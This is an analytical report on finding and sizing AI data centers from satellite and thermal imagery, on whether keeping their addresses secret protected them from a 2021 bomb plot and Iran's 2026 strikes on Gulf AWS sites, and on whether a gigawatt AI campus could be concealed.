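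Designs also vary between countries and companies. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, where they are harder to recognize. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. A substation next to a data center may serve a neighboring factory.

Small data centers lack these distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling towers and large chiller plants make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

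In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program for recognizing data centers found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the building. AI campuses, however, are far above 10 MW.

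### How Epoch AI gets from a picture to a chip count

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database. It first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, its staff searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

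When an operator discloses only a county, as Google mostly does, a searcher can use free pictures to find the few places where someone has recently cleared hundreds of acres, and then look closely at those. This avoids buying sharp pictures of the whole county, which would cost at least $30,000 for 2,000 square kilometers at the lowest price above.

Once they have the site, Epoch AI's staff identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. They estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas then give the power:

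computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of total power to computer power. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for all hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information.

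The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = computer power / (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers everything else in the server hall that uses electricity, such as memory and network equipment. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI sets it at 1.74. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and dividing by the speed of an Nvidia H100 gives the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

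Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site uses. It bases this on its own estimates of what the owner was buying and assumes that chips go into service three months after they are sold.

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to check against, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Its errors at new sites may be larger, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means about 71 to 140 MW for a site estimated at 100 MW.

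Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once used its cooling tower model on Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

### A worked example in Omaha

One of the buildings on Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

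144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the model measured the towers very well.

Dividing the site's cooling capacity by the cooling overhead gives the computers' power. In Epoch AI's method, cooling capacity falls between the computers' power and the site's total power, so the overhead for a hyperscaler should be between 1 and 1.2. With an overhead of 1.1, chosen for this example, the computers could draw 191 MW.

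But Epoch AI lists only 79 MW per building in Omaha, less than half of what the cooling towers suggest. Its estimates for the site also draw on regulatory filings, chip availability and chip efficiency. Google may have installed spare towers or allowed for more powerful equipment later. Cooling towers, like backup generators, indicate something closer to an upper limit than to the power a building actually uses.

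If the 79 MW figure is correct, the building's total power is 79 × 1.2, or about 95 MW. Suppose it holds chips that draw 500 watts each and run half as fast as an H100 (both figures are invented). With the overhead of 1.74, each chip accounts for 870 watts, so 79 MW could support about 91,000 chips, or 45,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI assigns every building in Omaha the same power, but very different amounts of computing:

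| Building | Start of operation | Power of the computers | Computing capacity added (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power, because it assumes Google will fill the building with newer chips. Images would not show that difference. Buildings 4 and 5 were still empty land in May 2026, but Epoch AI expects them because Google had cleared enough ground for both.

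### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Thirteen months later, the database covers 96 sites, which hold an estimated 46% (90% confidence interval 30–79%). Epoch AI estimates that the computers at those sites can draw 15.1 GW, and the sites as a whole 19.6 GW.

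The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Its data also include few sites in China, only three of the 86 mapped in Globaia's *The Build-out*. Globaia attributes the low count to a lack of open sources that would confirm more.

### Ajman

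In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centers in the Middle East, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW, 100,000-square-meter data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this, showing the outline of the site and freshly disturbed ground. A sharper image from May 2024, five months earlier, already shows two fenced construction yards.

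Later announcements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the data center's "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found a picture from 18 days earlier in which the foundations were unfinished. Stronger evidence comes from pictures taken after the announcement, on May 28 and June 10, when workers were still laying what looked like concrete slabs. On August 22, part of the main building was still bare foundation. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

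Khazna also fell behind schedule. It first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after breaking ground. In April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after breaking ground. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months to build.

Khazna had already publicized the project, so the pictures revealed only its progress. A company can exaggerate in press releases for months before reporters visit, but anyone with a free account can check its claims against such pictures.

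### Colossus

Elon Musk's AI company xAI quickly built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local chamber of commerce announced the project at a press conference that June, so its location was public, but people disputed how much power equipment xAI had installed there.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* is an account by lawyers who campaigned against the site's gas turbines. Residents noticed the turbines soon after the announcement, but when the center asked the county health department for permits that August, the department had none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The center then arranged a flight over the site, and in April it published photographs showing 35, more than twice as many. (The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, which doesn't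 fit the county's reply.)

The 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center could generate 422 MW, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. The photographs of them came from an airplane, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks a commercial satellite image would have worked just as well.

County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits because they were temporary. The Greater Memphis Chamber, which defended xAI, said the company was removing some of them because it now had more grid power, and that about half of the remaining turbines would run until a second substation was ready that fall. The law center instead links the removal of the last unpermitted turbines to the NAACP's June notice that it intended to sue.

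In July 2025, the county approved a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite picture from October shows 12, which the Federation of American Scientists takes as a sign that xAI was keeping to the limit, though one picture can only show compliance on the day it was taken. The law center appealed the permit and the county's policy on temporary turbines, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

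The study also used Colossus to test power estimates. Epoch AI's method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW based on the cooling equipment. The published figure, 300 MW, falls within that range, but the estimate is not very precise, since the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

The substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had published an annotated Google Earth image of two of them, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so the study estimated that it supplied another 150 MW. An announcement from the utility confirmed that it was building a substation to supply 150 MW more. The estimate relied on the utility's published figure for a similar substation nearby, so an analyst with only the image would have to be much more cautious.

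### Using heat to tell a running site from an idle one

After the photographs came out, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An ordinary photograph can't show how many are running, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which records heat from surfaces. Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were hot in those images.

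In Southaven, Mississippi, xAI set up 27 turbines without permits to power a second data center, Colossus 2. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, a drone with a thermal camera recorded 15 of the 27 in operation, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November. A thermal image shows only what is hot when it is taken, so this one missed at least three turbines that had run at other times.

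Mississippi's environmental regulator told Floodlight that the turbines were mobile units, exempt under state law, and that the federal rule left permits to the states. xAI did not respond to Floodlight. In March 2026, the regulator approved a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven, which the law center has appealed. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* describes the lawsuit the NAACP filed in April over the 27 turbines. In May, the NAACP asked the court to order xAI to shut its turbines down while the case continues.

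Thermal cameras can also show whether a data center itself is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, on March 9, 2026. One 50 MW building had a reported startup date of October 2025, and from the air it looked finished, with all its cooling equipment on the roof. In the thermal images, that equipment was uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the building wasn't operating, since computers drawing tens of megawatts would have produced obvious heat. A second building, also marked "operational" in an industry list, was still a steel frame.

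SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits from finding that public reports are wrong. But it published the images, and a building near full load would be hard to mistake for an idle one. A hall with only a few servers running might look almost as cold as an idle hall.

Satellites can also take thermal pictures, though less sharp ones than a drone can. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises pictures with a resolution of 3.5 meters, good enough to pick out individual substations and groups of chillers. The British company says it can detect a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. Its customers include investors, who want early warning of project delays.

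SatVu has less evidence that it can detect when a data center opens than that its images are sharp. Its published example, released in December 2025, is a single image of a well-known bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image shows which equipment was hot, but not whether SatVu would have noticed the day the site opened. The camera on the satellite that took it had failed by the time the image was released, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A replacement satellite launched on March 30, 2026, and SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to pass over a site 20 times a day.

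Older satellite records can also reveal a data center's heat, though only as a warm patch in the landscape. A Pulitzer Center story used 25 years of images to show a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay.

An ordinary satellite image can sometimes show that a data center is running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites such smears on many cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings in Utah were running.

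### Confirming a site is easier than finding one

The Federation of American Scientists does not recommend satellite images for finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. Outdoor cooling fans are the most useful sign, but Amazon's standard building has no obvious ones, according to Epoch AI, even though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

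A blind search is much harder because few large buildings are data centers. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, 100 of them data centers, and an analyst recognizes every data center but mistakes 1% of the other buildings for one (all three figures are invented). The analyst will flag the 100 data centers and 999 other buildings, so a flagged building has about a 9% chance of being a data center.

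If a news story narrows the search to a county with 50 large buildings, one of which is the data center, the analyst will flag the data center and, on average, raise about 0.5 false alarms. The analyst is no more accurate than before, but there are now few enough false alarms to check easily.

Images become useful once a searcher has a hint about where to look, so a developer that keeps a project out of the news makes it harder to find, at least for a while. Very large campuses are easier to find without a hint because few other projects clear so much land. Epoch AI, for example, came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

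### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing because it was hard to tell from them how many chips a site held, what kind they were or how much power it used.

The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images can confirm what a company has built outside, how far construction has progressed and roughly how much capacity a site has, though it agrees that they cannot show the chips inside.

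Epoch AI's results since then have mostly answered the objection as it applies to power. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a gigawatt campus. But it is an estimate of capacity rather than use, because an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast their fans are turning. Epoch AI says large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity.

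Heim and Pilz were right about the kind of chip, as the Omaha figures show. Even telling an AI data center from other data centers can be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that AI chips are not physically distinctive and that, according to a 2024 estimate, more than 80% of the power used in data centers went to work other than AI. It suggests that liquid cooling for the newest chips might reveal an AI site, but some powerful chips can still run on air cooling.

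Pictures also can't show what the computers are doing or for whom. Two buildings with the same chips and heat output could be used for different work, such as training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha campus but marks this as speculative.

The inner layout is mostly invisible too, but a sharp image taken before the roof goes on can show the foundations. An analyst may be able to estimate from these how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Satellite companies keep selling old images, so an operator that wants to hide the layout has to plan for this before construction begins.

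## Whether hidden addresses have prevented attacks

Nobody can count the attacks that hidden addresses have prevented, because a person who gives up after failing to find a building seldom leaves a record. But known attacks and plots can show whether secrecy hindered the attackers. Two well-documented cases are a 2021 plot to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia and Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

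### Seth Pendley's plot

On January 8, 2021, a member of the public told the FBI about posts on MyMilitia.com, a forum for organizing militia groups. A user called "Dionysus" was planning "a little experiment" that could be dangerous, and when someone asked what outcome he wanted, he answered "death." According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*, a confidential source gave the FBI the user's email address, which led to Seth Pendley of Wichita Falls, Texas.

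In late January, Pendley began writing to another confidential source on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and said he wanted to attack data centers with C-4 explosives. He sent the source a list of possible targets in late February and later showed him a hand-drawn map of the one he had chosen. According to the criminal complaint, cited in Washingtonian (2021), he also ordered a map of Virginia and painted his silver Pontiac black with a peelable rubber coating.

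Pendley had a target but no explosives. On March 31, the source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as a supplier. On April 8, the employee gave him inert devices and showed him how to arm them. FBI agents arrested Pendley after he loaded the devices into his car. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

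Neither document explains how Pendley located the data center, but finding it can't have taken him long. About a month passed between his first messages to the source and the list of targets, and he may have spent very little of it searching. Even if the search took a few weeks, the delay was useful mainly because the FBI was already watching him. He failed because someone reported his posts, and the data center's fences and guards played no part in stopping him.

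Amazon's silence about its customers didn't discourage Pendley either. He assumed that federal agencies used the servers and hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet."

One case can't show how often secrecy works. Suppose ten people think about bombing a data center and nine drop the idea because they can't find one. Court records would include only the tenth, so secrecy would look useless.

### The first strikes in the Gulf

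The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, Iranian Shahed drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets, hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on March 1. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI calls this the first use of military force against public cloud infrastructure. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* gives different dates, with one site hit on March 1 and the other two on March 2.

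AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Particle News, a news aggregator, described two of the UAE region's three availability zones as "significantly impaired." AWS warned that the region could not "reliably support customer applications." The damage disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

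Amazon kept secret the addresses of the data centers hit in the Iran strikes. Haranas (2026) notes in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon opened in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, too late for those sites to appear on the leaked 2015 list.

### What Iran knew

It remains unclear how Iran found the buildings. RUSI thinks Iran very likely targeted the two data centers in the UAE deliberately, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and drones of this kind can easily hit a building that large. The first damage in Bahrain is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting, since the drone only landed nearby.

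Iran struck so early in the war that it probably had the locations beforehand. It could have gotten them from satellite images, local paperwork, a contractor, a customer or someone who lived in the area, and no public evidence favors one of these sources over the others. In *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says that the big operators' data centers are massive and hard to hide. He is probably right, but he was speaking about data centers in general, not about how Iran found its targets.

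The UAE region's third zone was not among those reported as badly damaged. Iran may not have known where the zone's buildings were, but it may also have chosen other targets or lost drones to air defenses. Only Iran's planners could confirm which explanation is right. If secrecy protected any of Amazon's data centers that morning, it probably protected the ones in this zone.

Iran seems to have known much less about who used the buildings. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was running work in them. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of its armed forces that claimed the strikes, told state media that it wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy forces. If that was true, Iran was using the attack to learn information that Amazon kept secret.

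RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and to disrupt the daily lives of people who had felt far from the war. Almost any large American data center in the region would have served both purposes, whoever used it.

Secrecy about users can put more buildings at risk. Under the laws of war, a data center that does only civilian work is protected. One that also serves a military can be a lawful target, but only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish client lists or say which building holds whose data, and they can move the work elsewhere at any time. RUSI points out that an attacker therefore can't reliably tell which data centers serve a military. A scrupulous attacker might hold back because of that uncertainty, but a less scrupulous one can treat every data center as a military target.

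### Later threats and strikes

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. According to Small Wars Journal, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found in March that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Iran also named 18 companies, including Cisco and the Emirati AI company G42, according to w.media.

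The IRGC repeated its threats on March 31. Two days later it said on X that it had struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had caused a fire at a company's facility but didn't name the company. The *Financial Times* identified it as Amazon that same day, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). Withholding the name could hardly have kept it from Iran, which was publicly naming Amazon as its target.

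Months after the first attack, cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it was "destroyed", according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

On April 3, IRGC Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi planned for OpenAI. A caption over a satellite image of the campus read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Zolfaghari said Iran would attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. A ceasefire was in place by April 9.

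Officials in the UAE had been promoting the 5 GW complex since May 2025, so it was easy to find, although the video's caption implies that Google had hidden the campus on its maps. Because the construction site was so well known, the video doesn't show that Iran could find a data center nobody had announced. The strikes on Amazon are better evidence of that.

Iran had 29 facilities on its list and is known to have hit only a few data centers. It had a limited supply of drones and missiles and many other targets, which seem more likely reasons than secrecy. Secrecy might still have protected some of the listed facilities, because a list can name a facility without giving its exact position.

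### Holding back satellite pictures

Soon after the first strikes, the supply of new satellite images of the region began to shrink. In early March, Planet Labs, a Californian company whose images journalists and researchers use widely, began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. It normally delivers its sharpest images within a few hours.

On March 11, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The company wanted to keep its images from being "tactically leveraged by adversarial actors" against allied personnel and civilians. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet didn't say whether the US government had asked for the change. On April 4, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the government had asked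 all satellite companies to do so, Reuters reported (Shakil, 2026). The hold applied to images taken since March 9 and was to last until the conflict ended.

Officials were mainly worried about American troops and bases, not data centers. A four-day-old picture is of little use for targeting a ship, which may have moved, but it still shows where a data center is. Iran had already struck the two data centers in the UAE before the first delay began, and anyone with earlier pictures of the region could keep using them.

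The hold could have hidden the results of later strikes, though, so that an attacker wouldn't know whether a building was still working and needed to be hit again. But AWS was describing the damage on its public status page because its customers had to know whether to move their work, and it couldn't easily warn thousands of them without also informing Iran.

The hold on satellite images probably did the most harm to people who checked what the armies were doing. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* opinion video on the subject. Early in the war, satellite images had shown that US missiles hit civilian targets and that American bases had suffered more damage than the Trump administration admitted. One tool for tracking destruction in Gaza combines free European images with sharper American ones. Without the American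 images, its users have trouble telling what kind of building was destroyed or what weapon hit it. An expert interviewed by Space.com feared that the hold would set a precedent (*'It probably will start a precedent'*).

That loss of detail matters much less to someone looking for a data center. The free Sentinel-2 pictures are too coarse to identify a weapon but sharp enough to show a very large building. Some suppliers are also unlikely to withhold images at Washington's request. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) quotes Kevin O'Connell, whom it describes as the head of the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China could easily provide images of the same areas. Abdel-Ghani reports that other experts warn the restrictions will send customers to Chinese companies without making anyone safer.

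It isn't clear how much of the hold still applies. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. But Abdel-Ghani's November article describes the restrictions as still in place, growing, and covering much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. It says Vantor has similar limits, which the company attributes to its own policies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) included a map of the restricted areas on November 29, and NEWSru.co.il also described the limits as current on December 2. These accounts seem to draw largely on the *New York Times*, so they don't confirm one another.

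Planet was releasing at least some pictures of the Gulf in the meantime. Abdel-Ghani's article includes one of a Saudi airport on September 18. Perhaps Planet lifted the general hold in the summer and kept, or later reintroduced, narrower limits. The restrictions may become more formal, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

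### RAND's study of what attackers need

American officials had faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when federal agencies removed maps and databases from public view. Two agencies asked RAND, a research organization, whether such information really helped attackers. *Mapping the Risks* (2004), the resulting study by RAND, considered both what attackers would need to know and what they could get. (One of its authors was a Kevin O'Connell, apparently the same one who doubts that the satellite restrictions will work.)

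The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices that published geographic information. They picked the 629 datasets from these programs and offices that looked most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. They then asked whether each dataset would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

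| RAND's judgment | Share of the 629 datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | under 6% | at most 37 |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | under 1% | at most 6 |
| Critical, meaning the attack could not go ahead without it | 0% | 0 |

Agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets in the second row by the time RAND published its report. RAND also sampled more than 300 nonfederal sources, such as companies, universities and state agencies, and found that they often offered the same information or better.

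RAND explains the low numbers by noting that information for choosing and finding a target was abundant, but information for planning an attack, which can require knowing the target's layout, weaknesses and current security, was scarce. An attacker was more likely to get the scarce information from textbooks, from people who knew the type of facility or by observing the target directly. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, concludes that attackers usually need more detailed and more recent information than the public can get.

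RAND thought withholding locations was "unlikely to be a major impediment" to attackers. It made an exception for weak points that aren't obvious or widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network. A data center's internal layout fits that exception better than its address does.

RAND also observed that attackers adapt their methods to what they know. Someone who can't learn enough about a site to break in may instead attack it from a distance or use a weapon that damages a larger area. Iran, for example, flew a drone into a building without needing its floor plan. Hiding a site's layout therefore helps protect it from burglars but gives it little protection from an air force.

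The study has limits as evidence about data centers. RAND mostly considered places such as dams, refineries and airports, which are easy to recognize, while a data center can pass for a warehouse. The researchers also judged for themselves what information would be useful to attackers, and couldn't observe real ones. On the other hand, they wrote before Google Earth existed, and far more information is public now. They acknowledged that an attacker might combine several harmless pieces of information into something more valuable, and investigators now find data centers this way, using permits and company records.

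### Spare capacity and physical protection

Amazon's better defense in the Gulf was having data centers elsewhere. The company arranges its services so that losing one data center matters little, Chapple told Chan, because others in the same zone take over its work. Losing several at once is much harder to absorb. If the work is spread evenly over *n* equal zones and *k* of them fail, the rest can carry everything only if each was using no more than this share of its capacity:

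*u* = (*n* − *k*) / *n*

With three zones, a company can normally use at most 67% of its machines if it wants to withstand the loss of one zone, and 33% if it wants to withstand the loss of two. To survive what happened in the UAE without moving any work abroad, Amazon would have needed three times as many machines there as it normally used.

Zones also protect much better against accidents than against war. All the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometers of each other. Suppose, to use invented figures, each of three zones has a 0.5% chance of destruction in a given year. If the dangers are unrelated, like separate fires, the chance of losing all three is 0.005<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8 million. Now suppose the only danger is a war, which has a 1% chance of happening that year and would give each zone a 50% chance of destruction. Each zone's risk is still 0.5%, but the chance of losing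 all three is 1% × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 800.

On September 15, 2026, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones, Haranas reports. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* says the losses show the limits of spreading data over zones in one region. A copy in another country would have saved the lost data, whether or not Iran knew where the original was.

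However, some customers must keep their data inside one country and can't use that protection unless the rules change. RUSI mentions Estonia's "data embassy", which stores government data abroad, and Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack. Spare capacity is also expensive. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI already is.

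Physical protection did less in the Gulf because the data centers had guards, fences and cameras, which keep out intruders but don't stop drones. Dennis Murphy, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted in Small Wars Journal, describes commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without their own air defenses. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike a secret address, thick walls or a layer of rock would still protect a building after the enemy finds it. But they would cost far more than secrecy, and RUSI notes that governments haven't settled whether to require such protection for foreign companies' data centers, or what those companies would owe in return.

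### What a hidden address bought

The evidence includes one bomber and one army, but no documented case in which a missing address stopped a vandal, thief or spy. The table's entries for those three are inferred from what each would need.

| Attacker | What hiding the address probably buys | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal from far away | The most, since many may give up or go elsewhere | Fences and cameras |
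| Lone bomber | Some delay, at most a few weeks in Pendley's case | Tips to the police, barriers at the site |
| Thief with a source inside | Almost nothing | Vetting staff and limiting who can enter |
| Foreign intelligence service | Nothing, though hiding tenants' names may cost it some effort | Vetting staff and encrypting data |
| Armed forces | Nothing that is visible in the Gulf strikes | Copies in other countries, air defenses |

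The bomber's row in the table is based on a man who announced his plans on a public forum. The police would have had less warning of a quieter plotter, so delaying him by a few weeks while he searched for the address might not have helped them stop him. A less persistent plotter might have given up the search.

Amazon's secrecy about its Gulf addresses may have kept away people who never got as far as planning an attack. But Iran could also reach the other Amazon data centers in the region that customers relied on, and some customers who had no copy elsewhere lost their data.

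## Whether a gigawatt AI campus can be concealed

Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt AI campus is very hard to hide, because thousands of people from many organizations build it and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. It therefore considers the common comparison between the race to build advanced AI and the Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bombs in secret, "somewhat inapt."

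Others think a determined state might hide a large AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner uses active concealment, which means suppressing or disguising the signs that would give a site away. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider it feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts covertly.

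The two sides disagree less than they seem, because they are considering sites of different sizes. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 100 to 200 MW, and a gigawatt campus holds around a million H100-equivalents. None of these writers claims that a state could hide a million in one place, but they haven't proved it impossible either.

Concealment is most plausible for a state that controls its own permit offices, power companies and press. An American company has to file public records that reveal the campus's location.

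### Getting rid of the heat

A campus drawing 1 GW must get rid of about 1 GW of heat for as long as it runs at full power, and in practice only air and water can carry that much away. For air or water that simply gets warmer, the flow required is

flow = power / (heat capacity × temperature rise)

where heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm one cubic meter by 1 °C, about 1,200 joules for air and 4.18 million for water. A cooling tower evaporates water instead, and each cubic meter absorbs about 2.4 billion joules as it evaporates.

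| Method | Heat removed per cubic meter | Flow for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 15 °C | 18,000 joules | about 55,000 cubic meters a second |
| Water evaporated | 2.4 billion joules | about 36,000 cubic meters a day |
| Water warmed by 10 °C | 42 million joules | about 24 cubic meters a second |

The air needed to cool the campus would fill 22 Olympic swimming pools every second. At 10 meters a second, it would need 5,500 square meters of intake openings and about as much again for exhaust, far more than an ordinary-looking warehouse has.

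Evaporative cooling takes less equipment. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha campus can handle about 30 MW each, so a gigawatt would take about 33 of them, with 67 fans more than five meters across. They would evaporate 9.5 million gallons of water a day, almost ten times the average daily use of Google's data centers in The Dalles in 2021.

Cooling with running water takes the least space. A flow of 24 cubic meters a second, moving at 3 meters a second, fits through a tunnel 3.2 meters wide. Once mixed in, the discharge would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic meters a second by only a quarter of a degree. Epoch AI notes that hot water can harm river wildlife and that US law regulates such discharges, but a state trying to hide a campus may disregard such concerns.

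A gigawatt campus could not hide its heat in the ground. One year's heat would warm about 0.8 cubic kilometers of rock by 20 °C, and rock conducts heat far too slowly to spread it that widely. So a campus that uses air or cooling towers will be visible from above, but one beside a large river or the sea might not be, at least by its heat.

### Chips, money, workers and power lines

The computers take up little room. A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 5,600 racks of 72. Each rack covers about half a square meter, so without aisles they would fit on less than half a soccer field. OpenAI's campus in Abilene covers 875 acres, or more than 450 soccer fields, because of everything around the racks.

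Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. A large government could hide that in a classified budget. It would have more trouble hiding the builders, since the Abilene campus had about 3,000 on site at once and takes around two years to build. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, but even that was long enough for the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, to pass over about 24 times.

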